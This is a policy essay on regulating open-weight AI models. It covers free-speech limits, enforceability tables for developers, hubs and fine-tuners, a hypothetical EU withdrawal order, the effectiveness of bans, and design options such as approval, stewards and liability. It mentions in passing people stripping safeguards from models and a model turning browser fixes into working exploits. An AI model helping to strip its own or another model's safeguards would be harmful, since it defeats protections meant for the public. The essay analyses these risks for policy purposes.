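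Even a victory would leave much regulation in place. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a DVD-decryption program was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. Duties to disclose information may also survive. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported in March that a court had found California's training-data law, which xAI is challenging, likely constitutional as a regulation of commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, caution that other disclosure laws may fare worse. First Amendment rulings also do not bind the EU, Britain or China.

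### Why the encryption precedent may mislead

The encryption controls partly succeeded, since they slowed the spread of strong encryption for years. Most people now regard that delay as a loss, because encryption protects those who use it. Criminals and journalists could both hide messages with PGP, but it didn't help either of them break into other people's computers.

A capable AI model can enable its user to harm other people. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after Mozilla published the fixes but before users received them. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Delaying the spread of such abilities by even a few months could be useful if software makers spent the time speeding up their updates.

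Governments may therefore try harder to control model weights than they did to control encryption code. The United States gave up most of its encryption controls in 2000, when they were costing American companies sales and foreign alternatives were plentiful. It might tolerate much larger commercial losses to stop the spread of a model that could help cause mass deaths. Controls on weights might still fail, but the decision in 2000 is weak evidence that the government would abandon them.

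The contrast is sharper for some abilities than for others. A model that can find a flaw in a browser can help attackers exploit it or help the browser's developers fix it for everyone. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without also removing defensive ones. Biological weapons are a clearer case, because defending against them takes vaccines, laboratories and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which can't protect a population as quickly as a software update can fix a browser.

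### What open models give to defenders and researchers

Defenders of open release can reply that restricting weights also harms people. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and keep sensitive data in-house, without depending on a few suppliers who might refuse a request or cut them off. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and some research on how models work is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

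Another argument for open weights is fairness. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, according to research cited by Gomes. For most other countries, adapting someone else's model is the only affordable way to have one under their own control. For example, a Brazilian ministry that can't send citizens' records to a foreign company can't process them with a closed model hosted by that company, even if the model is better.

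Tse and colleagues accept these benefits but recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't supervise open models after release. Z.ai's support for a stricter threshold is more notable because the company has a commercial interest in releasing open models. The framework also compares a new model with existing tools, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

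Some of the benefits of publishing weights don't require publishing them immediately. Z.ai's security partners could work with GLM-5.3 before the public had the weights, and a developer could give researchers similar access. This helps a well-known university more than an unknown programmer in a poor country, who has no way to get early access.

Gomes also warns that restrictions could push people towards unsupervised channels. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of American AI chips. Both show that people evade restrictions to get things they want. But the employees mostly wanted convenience, and the smugglers dealt in chips, so we can't infer from either example how many people would seek out a dangerous model if the well-known ones stopped appearing.

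## Which obligations can be enforced, and on whom

Nobody knows how many people would look for a dangerous model after a government banned it. This uncertainty matters a great deal for a recall, but hardly at all for testing and documentation, which a developer can finish before release.

The ratings below apply when a regulator actively tries to enforce the duty. "Likely" means a better than 75% chance that most of the people or companies in that row would comply within a year, "possible" means 25–75%, and "unlikely" means less than 25%. These are judgments based on the software cases and on how model developers have behaved so far.

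| | Testing before release | Documentation | Keeping safeguards in modified versions | Incident reporting | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with assets in the jurisdiction | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely, for incidents it hears about | Likely on its own pages, unlikely for copies |
| Developer abroad | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Model hub | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Likely, for reports it receives | Likely on its own site |
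| Cloud or inference company | Possible | Likely | Likely if it runs the model, unlikely if it only rents out machines | Same | Same |
| Small fine-tuner | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Anonymous re-uploader | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### Developers at home and abroad

A developer with offices and customers in the jurisdiction will probably run whatever tests the law requires, because refusing could cost it much more than testing. The White House is already using this kind of leverage. It has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

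A company could minimally comply with a testing law by testing its model with the safeguards on, which would reveal little about what people will do with the model once it is released. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, describes a tougher test, much like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It also favours a stricter standard for open models, as Concordia AI and Z.ai do. A testing law would need to specify both the test and the standard.

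Developers can do little about the safeguards in other people's versions of their models. They could require safeguards in the licence, but Chae and colleagues point out that open-source licences rest on copyright, which may not cover weights because copyright requires a human author. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website only links to. Even if the licence were enforceable, the developer usually wouldn't know who was breaking it. For the same reason, its incident reports would mostly cover incidents it heard about from users, researchers or the news.

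A government that can't seize anything from a foreign developer has to use something the company wants. MacCarthy would make access to the American market depend on following American safety rules. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for keeping powerful chips out of China, partly because this hampers the training of models beyond the reach of American law. A developer with many American customers might test and document its models to keep its access to the market. A Chinese developer probably wouldn't recall a model worldwide for that reason, because it could block visitors from one jurisdiction and carry on elsewhere, as Arch Linux 32 did with Brazil.

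Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because they would endanger China too. That shared danger is a plausible basis for a narrow duty to help prevent such weapons, but it gives Chinese companies little reason to report every incident to US or EU authorities.

### Hubs and cloud companies

A hub is unlikely to test the models it hosts, mainly because it takes specialists to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The number of models is a smaller obstacle. If an automated test took an hour per model, 220 machines could test Hugging Face's roughly 1.9 million models in a year, but the results would show little about that risk. A hub could more easily require developers of large models to upload their own test results.

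A short test could, however, show whether a model still refuses plainly dangerous requests. A hub required to keep out models without safeguards could use such a test to catch many of them, even if uploaders stopped labelling them "uncensored". The test would misclassify some models, and people could upload models designed to pass it, which is why that cell is marked only "possible".

A cloud company that runs a model for its customers can filter the output, keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls it considers ineffective, argues that firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act. But a cloud company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has loaded.

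### Fine-tuners and anonymous accounts

Partnership on AI separates reckless use of models from deliberate misuse. A student who doesn't realise that her fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards is reckless at worst, and would probably fix the problem if the hub warned her, but somebody who removes safeguards on purpose would ignore the warning. The category "small fine-tuner" covers both, so the rating for keeping safeguards is "possible".

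Most hobbyists who received a recall order would probably delete their uploads. The possibility of a fine was enough to make Dee Kitchen announce the closure of hundreds of forums. But many hobbyists would never see the order. Anonymous re-uploaders have even less reason to respond, so the only practical way to enforce a duty on them is to have the host take the files down.

| Forecast | Main reason | Confidence | What would refute it |
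|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with EU assets that receives a final withdrawal order takes the model off its own pages within 30 days | It has money and a business to lose | 95% | It still offers the weights on day 31, without a court's permission |
| A Chinese developer that receives the same order keeps publishing the model outside the EU | It can give up the EU without giving up its other users | 85% | It removes the weights worldwide |
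| If the US Treasury puts a Chinese developer on its sanctions list, Hugging Face restricts that developer's models within two weeks | GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code on the day of the sanctions | 85% | Its models are still freely available on the site after two weeks |
| In the same situation, the main American inference companies stop paying for or selling access through that developer | Fines apply even to accidental violations | 95% | A large one is still doing so after two weeks |
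| If hubs don't change their upload forms, fewer than a fifth of modified models carry the original's safety information at the end of 2027 | Uploaders rarely attach even the licence text | 80% | A random sample finds a fifth or more |
| A law addressed only to uploaders fails to halve the flow of new models without safeguards on Hugging Face, recently about 338 a month | Hundreds of scattered accounts make them | 85% | The same counting method finds fewer than 169 a month for six months, with no change in the site's own rules |

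### A withdrawal order from start to finish

Suppose the Lyon company publishes a larger model on 1 March 2027, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. In April, independent researchers remove its safeguards and find that it can plan attacks on the control systems of water-treatment plants. The European Commission confirms this and, on 10 May, orders the company to withdraw the model. By then 100,000 people have a copy, Hugging Face hosts 400 modified versions, and seven companies sell access to the model.

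The company deletes the weights that day. The order isn't addressed to Hugging Face, but the site soon removes the original to keep its protection from liability. It can find exact copies automatically because their files have the same digital fingerprint. Compressed and fine-tuned versions have different fingerprints, so Hugging Face has to search for them by name and through the field where uploaders credit the original. It finds 300 of the 400 in a week. European inference companies stop selling access, while American ones keep serving Americans because no American authority has told them to stop.

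Somebody posts the model on a Chinese hub, and others share it through BitTorrent. If 100,000 people have a copy and 99.9% of them delete it, 100 will still have one, and any of them can supply everybody else.

The order does remove the model from most European products. The law firm in Porto switches its chatbot to another model because it doesn't want to explain to clients why it uses one the Commission has banned. People who would have clicked a link now have to search for the model, and those without suitable hardware need a foreign company to run it for them. Use probably falls a lot, though perhaps by less than the 72% fall for Tornado Cash, because a model, unlike Tornado Cash, works just as well when few people use it.

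Attackers who downloaded the model in March still have their copies, and others may even learn from the publicity which model to look for. But the water companies also learn of the threat, and the model becomes less useful to attackers as the companies repair their systems. If the Lyon company had run the researchers' test in February, it could have prevented all 100,000 copies from being made.

Withdrawing a closed model is much easier. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Customers had no copies they could keep using, because the weights had stayed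 on the company's servers.

The letter may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain", since a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself. A plaintiff sued on 23 June, and Tech Policy Press reported in July that Commerce had eased the block. The episode is a good argument for open weights. A business that had built its product on Fable lost access to the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

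### Would a ban reduce harm?

In July 2026 some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter warning against premature restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas" (quoted by ComplexDiscovery). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation.

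MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, and wants to ban only models, open or closed, that fail a safety review. He rejects the argument that such a ban would restrict only law-abiding people. He notes that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people ignore the law, and he thinks gun bans have greatly improved public safety. He expects a banned model to end up on the dark web alongside stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies wouldn't go.

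He quotes the opposite view from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Amodei similarly objects to barring American businesses from using Chinese models, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei is right about that proposal, which would leave the weights online for everyone else. His objection is much weaker against blocking a dangerous release beforehand, because then the attackers don't get the model either.

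MacCarthy's comparisons make bans look more effective than they would be for published weights. An illegal gun has to come from a factory, a smuggler or a workshop, but anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing. Copyright is a closer comparison, and record companies have tried for years to get rid of youtube-dl without success. Bad actors could also share weights over BitTorrent and run at least the smaller models on their own computers, although MacCarthy claims they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a big company's servers.

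Still, a ban doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. What matters is whom it stops. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a ban puts off 72 of them, in line with the fall in Tornado Cash's use, 28 remain:

1 − 0.99²⁸ ≈ 25%

But determined people are harder to deter than casual users. North Korea's hackers went back to Tornado Cash while it was still under sanctions. If the ban stops only 10 of the 100 attackers, the risk falls to about 60%, which hardly justifies the burden on researchers. By contrast, casual users cause much of the harm from sexual images of real people, so a ban that stops most of those users prevents most of the harm.

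Opponents also argue that restrictions push activity out of sight. A Tech Policy Press article on export controls warns that companies will move to more permissive countries and governments will lose track of where models go. An older article in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would make developers check who was downloading them but do little about domestic misuse. Gomes expects less activity to move out of sight if governments offer an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. That would suit a university in Brazil much better than a flat ban, though anyone who wants to avoid monitoring would still go elsewhere.

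So far, there is more evidence that users will switch to foreign models than that developers will move abroad. A unilateral American ban on a model no better than Kimi or Qwen would therefore achieve very little. A ban on releasing a model well ahead of them could gain several months, if open models keep trailing by about that much. An August 2026 article in Just Security also says that export controls may gain time, though it is otherwise pessimistic about them.

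Few people in this dispute deny that open weights carry risks. According to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a committed supporter of open weights, they disagree about when those risks justify restricting a release and whether restrictions would mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. The June order against Anthropic should worry both sides because it suggests how abruptly a government might use a power to ban.

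*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the American government had neither imposed a blanket ban nor put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist for allegedly copying American models. Washington was relying instead on measures such as bans on government purchases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, which also mentions a proposal to hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

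### How people would respond to five designs

| Design | Most probable response | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government approval before a developer publishes weights | A First Amendment lawsuit | 85% | Nobody sues within a year of the law taking effect |
| Duties on hubs to remove dangerous models | Hubs remove too much, and some uploaders move to other sites | 90% | Fewer than one in 20 removed models appears on another public site within six months |
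| A steward role without fines | Established organisations comply minimally, and individuals ignore it | 75% | Most of the 22 busiest makers of models without safeguards accept the role within a year |
| Exemption for models trained with little computing | Developers stay just below the threshold | 70% | Two years of training estimates show no cluster below it |
| Liability for businesses that deploy models | Businesses demand guarantees and drop poorly documented models | 80% | Business use of such models hasn't fallen after two years |

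### Staged release and government approval

A law could require developers to release models in stages and publish the weights last, as Z.ai chose to do with GLM-5.3. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the developers can reduce the risks effectively. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that, for the most dangerous uses, some weights might go only to verified users. Such a restriction is easily broken. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week.

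Three bills before Congress would make review before release a legal requirement. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government testers inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that includes a power to shut models down. For open models, a power to block releases is more useful, because a government can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

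An approval system depends on the quality of its testers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, must evaluate models but can't block them, and a developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. Removing the deadline would create a legal problem. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's case objected to encryption licensing partly because it set officials no time limit. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

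The practical solution is a short evaluation deadline and enough staff to meet it. If a thorough evaluation took ten people six weeks, a team of 36, the size of the EU's evaluation unit in July, could complete about 31 a year. That is far fewer than the 95 notable models of 2025, but it may be enough for the most capable ones, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories.

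Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If open models keep trailing closed ones by three to seven months, they will pass today's best closed models about a year before those measures start. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so in the meantime, stopping a dangerous release would depend on one official's judgment.

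Large developers would probably comply with an approval system and keep more of their best models closed, as Meta has done with Muse Wonder. Foreign developers would comply only if they wanted the American market.

### Duties on hubs

Hubs are the easiest place to enforce documentation and removal requirements, because one change to a website affects every uploader. They also have little reason to defend any particular model. If wrongly deleting a model annoys one user but wrongly hosting one could bring a large fine, Hugging Face will delete models when in doubt. Legislators could reduce wrongful deletions by requiring hubs to let uploaders respond before removal, as GitHub has done since the youtube-dl dispute.

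Some uploaders would move elsewhere, as the makers of celebrity models did when Civitai banned their work. A hub that served only people trying to avoid safety rules would be smaller and easier to single out, but it might be in a country that ignored requests to close it. Legal duties on hubs would therefore work best against casual misuse and careless uploading.

### A steward for models

Legislators could extend the EU's steward role to AI models. A model steward could publish safety information, receive reports of problems and tell downstream users about them. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would give stewards a specific document to maintain. It would record which other models influenced a model, how the developer trained it to behave, and how it performed in safety tests.

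The Allen Institute for AI would be a natural candidate for steward. Most fine-tuners would be poorly suited to the role because they often lose interest in their models after uploading them. A steward would also do little about deliberate misuse.

If stewards faced large fines, organisations would avoid the role, and volunteers might decide never to form a legal entity. Without fines, the role would lead people who were already inclined to be responsible to produce better documentation, which is a modest benefit with little downside.

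### Exemptions by size or capability

Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models and none for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The American government's voluntary review instead exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Amodei's version is better because an exemption based on openness rewards a company for publishing its most dangerous model.

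A model's size is easy to measure, but distillation is making it a poor guide to danger. Capability is a better guide, but nobody can tell which models need a full evaluation without testing them first. Developers could start with a quick screening test and skip the full evaluation if a new model did no better on dangerous tasks than open models already in wide use. A regulator should compare new models with a fixed reference, and change that reference only deliberately, so that the standard doesn't drift with each release.

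Companies just above any threshold will lobby to raise it. California could exempt Linux with little harm, but legislators should be much more reluctant to exempt a model that could help with a biological attack just because a volunteer published it.

### Liability for deployers

Suppose a Munich recruitment company deploys a modified model that leaks applicants' medical records. A court can identify the company, and the company could have tested the model or chosen another. Holding such companies liable would give them a reason to ask where a model came from and what had been changed, which few fine-tuners now document. Insurers might ask too. Small developers could lose business customers if they couldn't afford to offer guarantees, and some companies would return to closed models whose suppliers would share the risk.

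Gomes notes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to act responsibly but does not address non-commercial misuse. A thief who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is already committing a serious crime, and the threat of a product-liability lawsuit won't deter him. The hospital's claim against him is worth little if nobody can find him.

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is simple enough when the model runs on the developer's own servers. With open weights, the developer would argue that someone else's fine-tuning caused the damage, and the victim might have no access to the modified version. A fair rule could hold the developer liable for behaviour present in the model it released, and the deployer liable for changes it made or accepted without checking. Open-weight developers would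 still lobby for an exemption, and if they didn't get one, some would probably stop licensing their most capable models to American businesses.
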